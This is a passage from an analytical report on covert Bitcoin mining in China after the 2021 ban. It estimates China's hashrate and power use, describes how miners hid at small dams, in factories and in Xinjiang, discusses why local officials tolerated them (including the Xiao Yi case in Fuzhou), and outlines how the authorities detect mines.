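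These limits are judgements, not a statistical confidence interval. A share of 20% would mean that Luxor missed 73 EH/s in a network of 940 EH/s. That can't be ruled out, but the only support is the top of an unexplained range that CryptoQuant gave before the Xinjiang crackdown.

### China before and after the ban

The next table compares these estimates with spring 2021, when China had between 46% and 60% of world hashrate.

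| | Spring 2021 | Mid-2026, Luxor's figure | Mid-2026, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| World hashrate | 180 EH/s | 940 EH/s | 940 EH/s |
| China's share of world hashrate | 46–60% | 12.2% | 8–17% |
| China's hashrate | 83–108 EH/s | 115 EH/s | 75–160 EH/s |
| Surviving fraction | – | 106–139% | 69–193% |
| Electricity use | 5.0–6.5 gigawatts | 2.1–3.5 gigawatts | 1.4–4.8 gigawatts |

China's share of the network has certainly fallen a long way, since even the highest current estimate is well below the lowest for 2021. But its hashrate is probably higher than before the ban. Luxor's figure exceeds the whole range for 2021, though only by 7 EH/s if China had 60% of the network then. At the lower end of the current range, China's hashrate would be somewhat below its old level.

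The electricity figures assume an average of 60 J/TH in 2021 and between 18.5 and 30 J/TH now. Canaan's specifications help to check these assumptions. Its 2018 machines needed 109 J/TH, its 2019 machines needed between 42 and 72.5, and its 2020 model needed 38. An average of 60 J/TH in spring 2021 therefore implies a fleet mostly of machines one or two years old, with some older ones. Canaan's 2022 models need 25 to 30 J/TH, and its 2024 models need 16.8 to 19.

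Covert miners may well use older machines than the world average. Philpot reports that machines needing more than 25 J/TH were losing money in early 2026 and going offline, while miners were installing new ones at 14 to 17 J/TH. But in late November, when 1,000 TH/s earned about $26 a day, a miner paying 3 cents per kilowatt-hour could run machines of up to 36 J/TH without a loss. Miners who expect a raid also have reason to prefer cheap old equipment.

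Mining in China very probably uses less electricity than it did before the ban, though the evidence does not quite rule out a return to near the old level. With 115 EH/s, China's machines would have to average 43 J/TH to use 5.0 gigawatts, the lower figure for 2021. A machine from about 2019 has that efficiency and would be profitable only with power below 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A few sites may have power that cheap, but it is hard to believe that the average site does. With 160 EH/s, an average of only 31 J/TH would be enough, and the break-even price would be 3.5 cents.

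If Luxor's hashrate figure is right, better machines explain all of this fall, since China's miners are making more guesses than before. The ban could still have saved electricity. Under the same efficiency assumptions (60 J/TH then and 18.5 J/TH now), mining worldwide grew from 10.8 to 17.4 gigawatts, because miners added machines faster than the machines improved. If China had kept 46% of the network, its miners would now use about 8 gigawatts, more than twice the 2.1 to 3.5 gigawatts that Luxor's figure implies. China's share was already shrinking before the ban, so the ban probably saved less than that difference.

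## How do small and off-grid sites stay hidden?

By the lowest estimate, miners in China were using 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026, about seven times as much power as downtown Dallas. Those who stayed after the ban hid their power use by splitting it among many sites or by buying power that never passed through the public grid. The fullest account comes from a miner in Sichuan whom CNBC interviewed in December 2021 and called Ben.

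### Ben's 6,000 machines

Ben had been mining since 2015. He kept about 1,000 machines on grid power, spread across the country and plugged into industrial power lines where friends had spare capacity. Another 5,000 ran on hydropower at two sites in Sichuan, of 12 and 8 megawatts. At one Sichuan site, he had paid a one-time fee to lease an entire power plant that was not connected to the grid.

These numbers are consistent. Ben owned machines from Bitmain's S19 series. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) uses the S19 as a baseline and equates 400,000 machines with 1.3 gigawatts, or 3.25 kilowatts each. At that rate, 5,000 machines need 16.25 megawatts, which leaves 3.75 of Ben's 20 megawatts for fans, electrical losses and spare capacity. A standard S19 runs at 95 TH/s, so the two sites could produce about 0.475 EH/s, or 0.25% of the network at the time.

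Ben is a single anonymous source. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also named off-grid power and small, scattered sites as the main ways of evading the ban, but it cited the CNBC article as its source, so it doesn't independently support his account.

Better support comes from Shimian County in Sichuan. According to ChainCatcher's *Multiple regions in Sichuan are cracking down on virtual currency "mining"* (2023), officials there had found more than 126,000 machines in 48 mining projects since 2021. That averages about 2,600 machines per project, close to the 2,500 per dam at Ben's two dams. Some of the 48 may have operated openly until the ban, so the count doesn't show how many started or continued in secret.

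### Who could stay

The largest mining companies had the money and foreign contacts to leave quickly. Some shipped their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States, while others left them in warehouses and ordered new ones for delivery abroad. Medium-sized miners were in the worst position, according to CNBC's sources. Machine prices had collapsed because so many people were selling, and a medium-sized mine running at full power was easy to detect by its electricity use. Small miners also found it hard to move abroad during the pandemic, but they could split up their operations and keep mining.

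What counts as a "small" site varies. Marshall Long, a miner with many friends still operating in China, told CNBC that they usually drew power from the grid in blocks of 20 megawatts or less. Ben now considered any single site above one megawatt sizable, although both his dam sites were far above that. A 20-megawatt mine holds about 6,000 S19s and is small only by the standards before the ban, when the Sichuan warehouse described by Caixin held 80,000 machines.

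Some miners ran much smaller operations. Forkast's *Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground* describes a man it calls Lee, who had moved his company's machines to North America and kept just over 20 of his own. He spread them over five rural locations, with only a few in each house. Lee compared this to home mining, but four S19s draw 13 kilowatts day and night, many times what an ordinary household uses, so they would still show up on the meter. He was protected because each load was too small to attract much interest and a raid on one house would leave him with most of his machines.

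Spreading machines this thinly can protect one person's income but can hardly account for the national total. Cambridge's estimate for January 2022 implies about 2.4 gigawatts, which is 120 times the capacity of Ben's two dam sites, or the load of about 185,000 houses with four S19s each. The scattered mining reported in Jiangsu, a coastal province, also added up to little. According to The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021), the province reported in October 2021 that about 4,500 internet addresses linked to mining together used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 10.8 megawatts, less than Ben's larger dam site could supply, and much of it was probably used to mine other currencies with graphics cards.

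Ben complained that grid power was expensive, but he could still afford it in 2021 because mining was extremely profitable. The network issued about 900 bitcoin a day that December, and with bitcoin near $47,000 and world hashrate at 194 EH/s, 1,000 TH/s earned roughly $220 a day. An S19 would have broken even with power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cheap hydropower raised Ben's profit, but it also put thousands of machines in one place, where a single raid could take them all.

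### Power that the grid does not measure

A small hydropower plant normally sends its electricity through a transformer, which raises the voltage, and then through a meter into the public grid. The grid company pays for the electricity that passes through the meter. A miner who connects a cable on the plant's side of the meter, an arrangement called "behind the meter", takes power before the grid company can measure it. The mine needs its own transformer to convert the power to a voltage its machines can use. According to CNBC, miners who could afford such equipment were already renting or building it before the ban.

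The grid company then has no customer account for the mine, no bill and no record of a load that runs at the same level day and night. It may notice that the plant is delivering less power than expected for the season, but low water or a broken turbine would have the same effect. If the plant is off the grid, as Ben's leased plant was, the company lacks even that clue. The mine can still be found through its noise, its waste heat, its internet connection or the people who work at the plant.

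Buying electricity directly from a power plant was common in Sichuan long before the ban. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining farms* describes the practice as a grey area and reports that the provincial government set up special industrial zones partly to control such deals. Mines in the zones registered with the government and paid a premium for a stable supply from the state grid. Most of the 26 mines ordered to close in June 2021 were in these zones, so registered miners were the first to lose power, while those with private deals were harder for the authorities to reach.

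Sichuan also has many plants to check. Forkast's *Sichuan shuts 1,360 hydropower stations for suspected crypto-related checks* reports that the province had 5,131 small hydropower stations on a list for environmental correction in mid-2021. The headline suggests a link with mining, but the water department gave only environmental reasons. Ben's two sites average 10 megawatts. If every site used that much, 240 plants, fewer than 5% of the number on Sichuan's list, could have supplied all the power that Chinese miners needed in January 2022. Many of the listed plants were surely too small for a mine of that size, but Yunnan also has small dams.

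Officials in Shimian, Sichuan, reported that they had cleared mining equipment from all 191 of the area's small hydropower stations. Forkast's *China’s Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining* reports that Yunnan's energy authority announced it had ended illegal supply from small and midsize stations. But in August 2023, inspectors in Liangshan, also in Sichuan, were still returning to stations where they had already confirmed that mines were shut, evidently because they thought miners might come back.

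### Mines inside other loads

A miner who stays on the grid can hide behind a customer that already uses a lot of power. One miner told The Block in October 2021 that people were making deals with factories, where a medium-sized mine would not stand out. Lee mentioned metal-processing plants that sold miners electricity. Miners have to trust everyone at the factory, since anyone there can report them. The mine must also be small compared with the factory. A one-megawatt mine adds 10% to the consumption of a ten-megawatt plant but doubles that of a one-megawatt workshop. Some miners also limited their running hours, which made their power use look less like a mine's.

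In Guangzhou, the authorities found 190 machines in what looked like an electric vehicle charging station. Forkast's *China busts crypto mining rigs disguised as EV charging ports* reports that the mine ran for more than 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, before the authorities found it. It had used more than 90,000 kilowatt-hours, according to CoinMarketCap's *Police Find Illegal Mining Rig at Car Charging Point*. That averages about 90 kilowatts, roughly as much as one fast charger, so the load was plausible for a charging station. But it is less than half a kilowatt per machine, and S19s running the whole time would have used almost seven times as much. The machines must have been much lower-powered, perhaps for mining another currency, or most of them were off most of the time.

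Miners disguised their internet traffic too. Foreign pools helped them use encryption and relay servers to make a large mine's traffic look like a few ordinary connections.

Miners also hid by switching off for a while. CNBC reports that many smaller operators doubted the government was serious in 2021, so they shut down for a few weeks and then restarted with more precautions. This fits hashrate figures suggesting that miners brought some machines back that July and August. Ben did the same on a smaller scale after a plant owner shielded him from an official inquiry. Mining is unusually easy to pause because each guess is independent of the one before. A miner who stops loses income for that time but no unfinished work, and can restart at once.

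### The winter of 2021–22

Miners who hide at hydropower sites still face a seasonal shortage of electricity. The rivers of Sichuan and Yunnan are high from May until late autumn, after which the plants produce much less. Before the ban, miners spent the dry season in regions with coal power, such as Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, and returned when the rivers rose. They were still doing so in spring 2021. A photograph published by Caixin (2021) shows a woman in Heishui county, Sichuan, on 2 May carrying parts of machines that had come from Xinjiang. By the end of that year the authorities had closed Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia to miners, who could then no longer go back to coal power there, at least officially.

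Kevin Zhang of the mining company Foundry told CNBC that China's share of the network would fall to 5% as the dams dried up. Foundry had an interest in miners leaving, since it had helped bring more than $400 million of mining equipment from China to North America, but his reasoning was sound if most covert miners depended on dams. However, Cambridge put China's share at 21% in January 2022, in the middle of the dry season. Its figures show China's hashrate rising by 30% from September, whereas a 5% share would have required a fall of more than two thirds, to about 9.4 EH/s.

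Much of the gap between China's measured share and Zhang's forecast may come from the Cambridge sample. If the pools outside the sample had no Chinese customers, China's share in January was about 7%, not far above the forecast. But this cannot explain the lack of a seasonal fall, because even on that extreme assumption China's hashrate rose from 11.6 EH/s in September to 13.1 EH/s in January. The loss of ViaBTC's data in December probably lowered the Chinese figure, if it had any effect. A switch from foreign to Chinese proxies could have masked a real decline, but most of that switch had probably happened by September.

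Miners also had reasons to keep running through the winter. At December 2021 prices, an S19 was profitable even on expensive grid power, so a miner whose dam was running low could gain by moving machines to a factory. Small dams also produce some power in the dry season, and a miner who had leased a whole plant for a one-time fee would want to use it. Winter power may therefore fall less than the yearly migration before the ban suggests. Miners had left Sichuan because coal power elsewhere was cheaper in those months, and without that option, some would have stayed and accepted a less profitable winter.

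Covert mining probably depended less on small dams than Ben's account suggests. Lee said in 2022 that many machines were still running in the northwest as well as the southwest, so some miners may never have left the northwest's coal regions.

Luxor's later estimates don't show a clear seasonal pattern either. They rise until October 2025, as they would if hydropower mattered, but fall between spring and June 2026, when the rivers were already rising. The falling price of bitcoin may have hidden a seasonal gain in 2026.

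### From Sichuan's dams to Xinjiang

Scattering machines on the grid has become much less profitable since 2021. The reward for each block has halved and the network has grown more than fivefold, so the 1,000 TH/s that earned about $220 a day when CNBC met Ben earned $26 in late November 2026. An S19 now breaks even at about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A more efficient machine, at 18.5 J/TH, breaks even at 5.9 cents, but few factories in eastern China buy power that cheaply. Even without the risk of being caught, miners who pay an ordinary grid price have little reason to continue.

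Xinjiang offers cheap power for mining on a larger scale than a few machines in a farmhouse. A miner there named Wang, who started in late 2024, told Reuters (2025) that much of the region's energy cannot be sent elsewhere and that new mining projects were under construction. A source at a mining-machine manufacturer also cited surplus electricity and computing capacity left by local governments that had built too many data centres.

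The next table shows roughly how large the sites described so far are. Except for Ben's sites and the charging station, the power figures are based on an assumed 3.25 kilowatts per machine. The warehouse figure is probably too high, since many machines used before the ban drew less power.

| Site | Machines | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One of Lee's rural houses | about 4 | 13 kilowatts |
| Guangzhou charging station | 190 | 90 kilowatts on average |
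| Ben's smaller dam site | about 2,000 | 8 megawatts |
| Average mining project in Shimian | about 2,600 | 8.5 megawatts |
| Ben's larger dam site | about 3,000 | 12 megawatts |
| Sichuan warehouse before the ban | 80,000 | up to 260 megawatts |

Nobody has published comparable figures for individual mines in Xinjiang. When miners there shut down in December 2025, Harper estimated that their machines had used between 1.3 and 1.63 gigawatts, though other observers thought the shutdown was much smaller. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show how large each mine was, since ten mines of 130 megawatts and 65 mines of 20 megawatts would both use 1.3 gigawatts. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* mentions anonymous posts from earlier in 2025 claiming that the authorities had raided several farms and seized hundreds of thousands of machines, but the newsletter could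 not confirm the raids. If five farms had lost 200,000 machines between them, they would have averaged 40,000 each, half the size of the old Sichuan warehouse.

The equipment is a better clue to the size of the sites. One of Harper's sources said that miners in Xinjiang had newer water-cooled machines as well as S19 XPs, a more efficient version of the S19. Water-cooled machines need pumps, pipes and outdoor coolers, which don't suit a farmhouse or a borrowed corner of a factory. People who install them presumably expect to stay long enough to earn back the cost. Brokers were also sending machines to the region in large batches. Given this evidence and Wang's report of new construction, the growth of 2025 probably came mainly from sites larger than Ben's, though their exact size is unknown. Some small mines may remain. A former miner in Sichuan told Reuters that some of his friends had recently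 gone back into the business.

Xinjiang covers about a sixth of China and much of it is nearly empty, so a mine there can be far from anyone who might complain. But distance does not hide it from the company that sells it tens of megawatts, or from officials who visit the area. Some operators even promoted their mines on Chinese social media, and Harper's sources said this prompted the investigation that led many miners to switch off in December 2025. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) concludes that mining in remote parts of the region had been tolerated as long as operators kept a low profile.

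## Why do local officials and power producers tolerate mining?

Mining mostly causes problems for the central government, while much of the money stays near the mine. It makes it harder for Beijing to meet its energy targets and to stop capital leaving the country. Miners pay for electricity in yuan and receive an asset they can sell abroad for dollars. Kevin Zhang of Foundry told CNBC that this access to money overseas was a big reason many miners kept their machines after the ban. These problems have little effect on a county that hosts a mine. The county gains a buyer for power that might otherwise go to waste, and perhaps a tenant for an empty building.

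The September 2021 notice gives provincial governments overall responsibility for enforcing the ban but leaves the work to cities and counties, so Beijing depends on the officials who have the most to lose when a mine closes.

### Who earns money from a mine

Before the ban, this conflict was fairly open. Lee, the miner with machines in five rural locations, told Forkast that many local governments had worked with miners to bring in extra revenue. In Inner Mongolia, 21 mines got discounted electricity until the region's industry department intervened, according to The Block's *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region are set to face* (2020). One of them belonged to China Telecom, the state-owned company that Ben, the miner in Sichuan, described to CNBC as the country's mining police.

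Power producers probably earn more from covert mining than miners have left after paying for electricity. In late November 2026, 1,000 TH/s earned about $26 a day, so 115 EH/s, Luxor's figure for China, would earn about $1.1 billion a year. If those miners use between 2.1 and 3.5 gigawatts and pay 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, their electricity costs between $550 million and $920 million a year. The price is an assumption, but miners with older machines would lose money if they paid much more. At that price, a 20-megawatt mine would pay its supplier about $5.3 million a year, and the owner of a small dam with no other buyer would lose all of that income if the mine closed.

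A power plant's financial interest in a mine can obstruct an investigation, as Ben's experience shows. He told CNBC that China Telecom refers suspicious activity to the central government, which contacts the province or town, whose officials then call the power plant. When they called about Ben's mine, the plant owner covered for him. Ben attributed this to luck and the owner's liking for him. But the owner was also making money from the mine, and an honest answer would have exposed the owner too, because the September notice forbids power plants to supply miners.

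### Xinjiang's surplus power

Xinjiang has a much larger version of the same problem. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) puts the region's renewable capacity at 169 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 64% of the total, which implies a total capacity of about 264 gigawatts. Most of the customers are far away. The big wind and solar hubs in China's thinly populated interior depend on power lines thousands of kilometres long, and these hubs waste the most electricity (The Japan Times, 2025). When the lines are full or demand is low, wind and solar farms have to reduce their output, which is called curtailment.

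Coal power makes the transmission shortage worse. *China’s clean-energy boom runs into the limits of its power grid* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that new coal plants have contracts guaranteeing their operation, and grid operators turn away wind and solar power to honour them. Xinhua reports that Xinjiang had sent 304 terawatt-hours (304 billion kilowatt-hours) of renewable electricity to other regions by March 2026, about 30% of its total electricity exports. Most of the rest presumably came from coal.

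The surplus dates back to at least 2015. Physics World reports that more than 30% of the available solar power in Xinjiang and neighbouring Gansu failed to reach the grid in 2015 and 2016. Estimates of current waste differ. China's National Energy Administration reported that 8.6% of solar output and 9.1% of wind output was curtailed nationally in the first half of 2026. Howe and Varadhan (2026) compare these figures with an estimate of 26.1% for wind and solar together, from the research groups GEM and CREA. Part of the gap arises because the official rate, according to Reccessary, excludes some output lost to market trading, grid-connection conditions and other "special" causes. Energy Connects' *China’s Wasting Too Much Renewable Power as Curtailments Rise* (2026) reports that the government raised the curtailment limit for energy-rich regions from 5% to 10% in 2024. Local authorities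 may use the excluded categories to stay within that limit.

The National Energy Administration stopped publishing monthly figures by province in March 2026, so this calculation for Xinjiang uses national rates. The region's wind and solar plants generated 146.7 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *数字丝路 乘“数”而上* (热米娜, 2026), an article on the website of China's statistics bureau. If they wasted 9% of their potential output, the loss was 14.5 terawatt-hours, an average of 1.7 gigawatts. At 26.1%, it was 52 terawatt-hours, or 5.9 gigawatts. Xinjiang alone may therefore waste about as much electricity as all of China's covert miners consume, and possibly more, since Power Peak Digest lists it among the provinces with the highest curtailment.

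State media portray Xinjiang as making better use of its power. *Xinjiang seen as cornerstone of renewables strategy* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the region's consumption of green electricity rose by 230% in 2025 to 43.43 terawatt-hours. Xinhua, however, gives that total as the volume of green power traded. Sales under green contracts and wasted power can both grow, because Xinjiang keeps adding wind and solar farms.

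The energy data support what Wang, the miner in Xinjiang, told Reuters about power that cannot be sent elsewhere, but they don't show that miners run on power that would otherwise be wasted. Solar surpluses come around midday, and wind surpluses vary with the weather. Mines are unusually good customers for this power because they are easy to pause, but a machine that runs only a few hours a day takes a long time to earn back its price. Miners with new equipment therefore probably buy coal power for the rest of the day, which also benefits coal plants that have spare capacity and no other customer.

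### Room in the data centres

Reuters' source at a mining-machine manufacturer also pointed to surplus data centres. An under-used data centre can offer a Bitcoin miner a building with cooling and a large power supply, where a heavy load running all night would not seem unusual, though the centre's servers would be little use for mining.

热米娜 describes four computing clusters in Xinjiang, in Urumqi, Changji, Karamay and Hami, with a combined AI computing capacity of nearly 30,000 petaflops by June 2026. (One petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second.) With chips as efficient as Nvidia's 2020 A100, that capacity would need about 40 megawatts, or perhaps 80 with the rest of the servers and the cooling. This is far less than the 1.3 gigawatts that Harper estimated for Xinjiang's miners, and would still be less if her estimate were several times too high. The region's official computing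 industry doesn't yet use enough electricity to replace miners as customers.

It is unclear how many data centres in Xinjiang stand partly empty, or whether any of them house miners. The manufacturer's explanation comes from one anonymous person. Officials elsewhere thought the risk was real. CoinGeek reports that in 2022 Gansu barred data centres from mining and ordered their operators to monitor power use, water use and how much of the facility was in use. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022) told operators to check their own sites and customers and sign a pledge not to mine. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. Like the call to Ben's power plant, this approach relies on businesses to give up paying customers.

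### Xiao Yi and the mine in Fuzhou

The best-documented case of an official protecting miners comes from Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province. In 2015, Xiao Yi became its Communist Party secretary, the city's most powerful official. The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021) reports that Xiao travelled to Germany with a businessman, Lin Qingxing, and signed a deal worth more than $1.6 billion with the mining company Genesis Mining. The city would provide land, resources and political support, Lin's company would build and run the site, and Genesis would supply the machines. The city government announced a "supercomputing" project and did not mention mining.

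According to *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary* (Yang, 2023), Lin's company ran about 160,000 machines daily and used about 10% of Fuzhou's electricity from 2017 to 2020. Many of these were not Bitcoin machines. Genesis later sued for the return of 60,580 Bitmain S9 Bitcoin miners and 560,000 graphics cards, which miners used for other currencies such as Ethereum. At six cards per computer, a common arrangement, this equipment would make about 154,000 machines, close to the official number.

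Xiao hid the mine from his superiors by falsifying the city's records. He told departments to make up statistics and to record the company's electricity under a different category. He also told the company to "put up a performance" when officials from elsewhere visited (Shen, 2023, *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession*). He did not try to hide the site itself. The city promoted the company as a model of its digital economy, and an employee recalled days when seven or eight groups of guests came to learn from it.

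Yang's account comes from a documentary that the Party's discipline commission made with state television while Xiao was awaiting a verdict, so its version of his motives deserves some caution. In it, Lin says he told Xiao that the company mined virtual currency, and argued that the project would count as a political achievement. He also hinted that he would return the favour after Xiao retired. Xiao admits to giving the company land, subsidies and credit. This support totalled more than 2.4 billion yuan (about $354 million).

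A dispute between the partners probably did more to expose the mine than its electricity use. In September 2018 Lin's company stopped paying Genesis and began sending the mined coins to its own accounts. Genesis sued the following year and complained to the German embassy, and the case eventually reached China's Supreme Court. The Block thinks this high-level attention revealed that the "supercomputing" centre was really a Bitcoin mine. If so, the mine could use a tenth of a city's power with little risk of central government action until Lin's company cheated a foreign customer.

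On 22 August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison and confiscated all his property. The sentence is a poor guide to the usual penalty for tolerating a mine, because it also covered about 125 million yuan ($17 million) in bribes. According to Shen (2023), *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*, the court dealt with the bribes separately from his support for mining companies and dated them from 2008, long before the Fuzhou project. Chinese media also reported a rumour that Lin had paid Xiao 8,000 bitcoin, which The Block could not verify. The rumour fits poorly with the court's total, because 8,000 bitcoin would have been worth $26 million even at the lowest price since the beginning of 2018, about $3,200.

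Almost everything Xiao did for the company came before the ban. The authorities put him under investigation in May 2021, four months before the national rules. He had broken a 2018 policy in which the central government told local governments to help mining companies leave the market and forbade new projects under any name. The case is good evidence that a city government could defy Beijing on mining for years. It doesn't show whether officials would still take that risk now that mining is banned and Xiao, the most senior official punished for supporting it, has been sentenced to life in prison.

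### Mining on the state's electricity

Three days after the Party announced Xiao's expulsion in November 2021, the NDRC said it would focus on large mines and those backed by state-owned companies (TechNode, 2021). Investigators in the coastal provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangsu had already found mining inside public institutions, but on a very different scale from Fuzhou.

In July 2021, Zhejiang's internet authority identified 4,699 internet addresses linked to mining, including 183 that belonged to 78 state entities. Inspectors found that 34 entities had mined deliberately and another 32 had computers hijacked by malware. The authorities stopped 68 machines and penalised 48 people, 21 of whom worked for state-owned companies or Party bodies. These details come from Forkast's summary of an article by the discipline commission. Global Times' *China's top anti-corruption agency to keep close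 watch on virtual currency mining* (2022) says all 48 worked for state-owned companies, but CNBC also gives the figure of 21.

These cases look more like petty theft of electricity than official protection. Staff could mine at work while their employer paid the bill, and CNBC notes that research institutions and schools sometimes get cheaper power. Even if all 68 machines had been 3.25-kilowatt S19s, they would have used about 220 kilowatts, less than 3% of the capacity of Ben's smaller dam site. Photographs from the inspections show stacks of graphics cards in what look like offices, according to The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies*.

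Jiangsu found that 21% of its 4,502 suspect addresses belonged to state institutions, compared with 4% in Zhejiang. Public employees in neighboring provinces are unlikely to have differed that much in how often they mined, so the two provinces may have counted differently. The Jiangsu figure also doesn't separate deliberate mining from malware, which accounted for almost half the state entities in Zhejiang whose cases inspectors resolved. Jiangsu's suspect addresses together used only 0.01% of the province's electricity, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021).

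China was short of electricity in autumn 2021, and Zhejiang, which imports much of its energy, had its own reason to look for miners. Its government complained about how much energy they used. Coastal provinces with too little power share Beijing's interest in closing mines, but Xinjiang does not, because it has power it can't sell.

### Ignorance, profit or indifference

Local officials may not know about a mine, may know and profit from it, or may know and not care as long as its operators stay quiet. This can vary by place and by level of government. In Fuzhou, the city's leader knew about the mining while his superiors received false statistics. The table shows the kinds of evidence that could distinguish these cases.

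| Evidence | Officials don't know | They know and profit | They know and don't care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity records | No account for the mine, or a convincing false one | An account with a discount or a changed category | An obvious load that nobody followed up |
| Money | Goes only to the power seller or landlord | Bribes, or revenue that officials want to protect | Too little to influence officials |
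| Reason for closure | Inspectors find the mine | Superiors step in, or the partners fall out | Publicity or complaints |
| After inspectors leave | The mine stays shut | Mines with good connections reopen | Mines reopen if they are discreet |

Local officials could plausibly be unaware of small sites. A county government could easily miss four machines in a farmhouse, and Ben's plant owner gave officials a false answer when they asked. Ignorance is much harder to believe for mines in Xinjiang that buy tens of megawatts, especially when some operators were advertising on social media. At the very least, the companies selling the power must know they have an unusual customer.

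A March 2022 statement by the discipline commission supports the idea that some people in government profited. It said that officials and employees of state-owned companies had abused their positions to take part in illegal mining and assist it, and that some mining had gone underground. However, the only senior official it named was Xiao, whose support for mining predates the ban. A local government that wants its power plants to stay in business also has a reason to leave a mine alone, even if no official profits personally.

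The evidence for political favouritism is weaker. Lee, who is anonymous, told Forkast that *guanxi*, the trading of favours through personal connections, would decide who could stay, but he was describing his first reaction to the ban. The claim that Fuzhou's government protected Lin when Genesis sued him comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Block. Both accounts are plausible, but neither identifies a mine that stayed open after 2021 because its owner knew the right official. Testing the idea would require comparing the political connections of owners whose mines closed with those of owners whose mines survived in the same county.

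Indifference explains what is known about Xinjiang somewhat better than profit does. Harper's sources said publicity set off the inspections of December 2025. If so, the mines' electricity use alone had not been enough to prompt them. But officials who were making money from the mines would also have had to act once Beijing was watching, so the timing alone doesn't rule out profit as a motive.

Local officials probably knew about the large mining sites in Xinjiang, or could easily have found out, and had little reason to ask. The sale of surplus power is enough to explain their tolerance without any bribes. A corruption case about conduct since 2021 would change this assessment. So would the electricity accounts of the mines that switched off in December 2025, which should show what price the mines paid and what type of business their suppliers had recorded them as.

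## How do the authorities search for miners, and what do they find?

A power plant that sells electricity to a mine is unlikely to report it, so the authorities also look for miners through companies that earn nothing from them. *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”* (2022), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, says that power companies watch for abnormal electricity use, telecom companies check internet traffic, banks look for unusual payments, and market regulators go through company registrations. Most of the published counts come from the internet traffic checks, and most of what those checks found was probably not Bitcoin mining.

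### Abnormal electricity use

A mine draws nearly the same power at every hour. Household use peaks in the evening and most factories slow down at night, so a grid company can search its meter readings for customers whose use has jumped and no longer drops overnight. According to The Block, China's grid utility was refining this kind of search in September 2021 and looked at homes as well as businesses.

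A flat electricity load is only a clue, because cold stores and data centres also run around the clock. The search also misses mines hidden in a large factory's load or behind the meter.

### Connections to mining pools

Public pools advertise their server names to customers, so anyone can compile a list of pool addresses. Telecom companies record which addresses exchange data and can compare these records with the list. NISL's *Mining Trojan Monitoring of CERNET* describes a system that does this every day for CERNET, the network that links China's universities.

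Traffic volume is little help in finding miners. *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021), a study of illegal mining at a university in Rio de Janeiro, found that mining uses almost no bandwidth because nearly all the work happens inside the machine. The 4,502 addresses that Jiangsu's telecom regulator found in October 2021 together had only 136.77 megabits per second of traffic to mining pools, according to Forkast's *China’s Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining*. That averages about 30 kilobits per second per address, less than an ordinary phone call uses.

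Network operators look for signs of mining in their traffic. *虚拟货币“挖矿”活动防治指南* (2022), a guide for universities in Guangdong, recommends checking for requests for the domain names of mining pools and for connections outside working hours or at regular intervals. At a university in Chengdu, Liu, Zheng and colleagues inspected the content of messages leaving the campus (*基于深度流量分析的挖矿行为检测与实践*). They could recognise the format mining software uses, block the connection and locate the computer.

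According to Fortune, once a telecom company has matched an address, it can identify the customer, and investigators can then trace the customer's electricity account. Some small miners wrote in chat groups that telecom staff had phoned them in early October 2021 about suspected mining and then come to inspect. The Block saw those messages and a photograph of what looks like a list from an investigation in Shanghai. Each line pairs a miner's address with a pool's address and gives the currency, which is mostly ether, the currency of the Ethereum network.

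Local government took part in the search, down to the sub-district level. In December 2021, according to its monthly security report, the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan received two warnings within a week about suspected mining on its network, first from CERNET's operating company and then from the sub-district office.

Miners can evade the simple version of this search by using a proxy, because the telecom company then sees a connection to an unlisted relay instead of a known pool. *Under the Dark* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) found 7,629 undisclosed pools and relays in 59 countries. Some relay software can also combine hundreds of machines' connections into one.

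The authorities' attempt to block the pools probably pushed more miners towards relays. *China's crypto censorship reaches over news outlets and mining pools* (The Block, 2021) reports that the names of major pools stopped working from ordinary Chinese addresses in late November 2021. Miners who wanted to continue had to connect indirectly, which made them harder to find by matching addresses. The block does not seem to have stopped much mining. *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) gives Cambridge's figure for China's share of the world total as 21% in December, close to the 22.29% for September. Because Cambridge's method relied on addresses, the steady share also suggests that few of these miners had switched to foreign relays. They may have used relays inside China, or the block may have had gaps.

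### Tip-offs, inspections and surcharges

In May 2021, Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for reporting mines. A neighbour or an employee may notice noise, heat or deliveries that no network search would detect. A hotline works better in a town than in a remote valley, and better when the people who notice the mine don't earn money from it.

Someone still has to visit the site, because a suspect address may belong to a deliberate miner or to a computer infected with malware. The Guangdong guide says universities should trace every address to find out which it is. They should hold a deliberate miner's equipment as evidence and report the case to discipline inspectors, but clean and reconnect an infected machine. In Zhejiang, inspectors made random visits to 20 state entities with 36 suspect addresses and found deliberate mining at 14 of the entities, Forkast reports. This suggests that address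 matching was a useful guide to where to look, at least among state entities. But inspections depend on how much access inspectors get, and both Ben's power plant and the Fuzhou mine kept outsiders from learning the truth.

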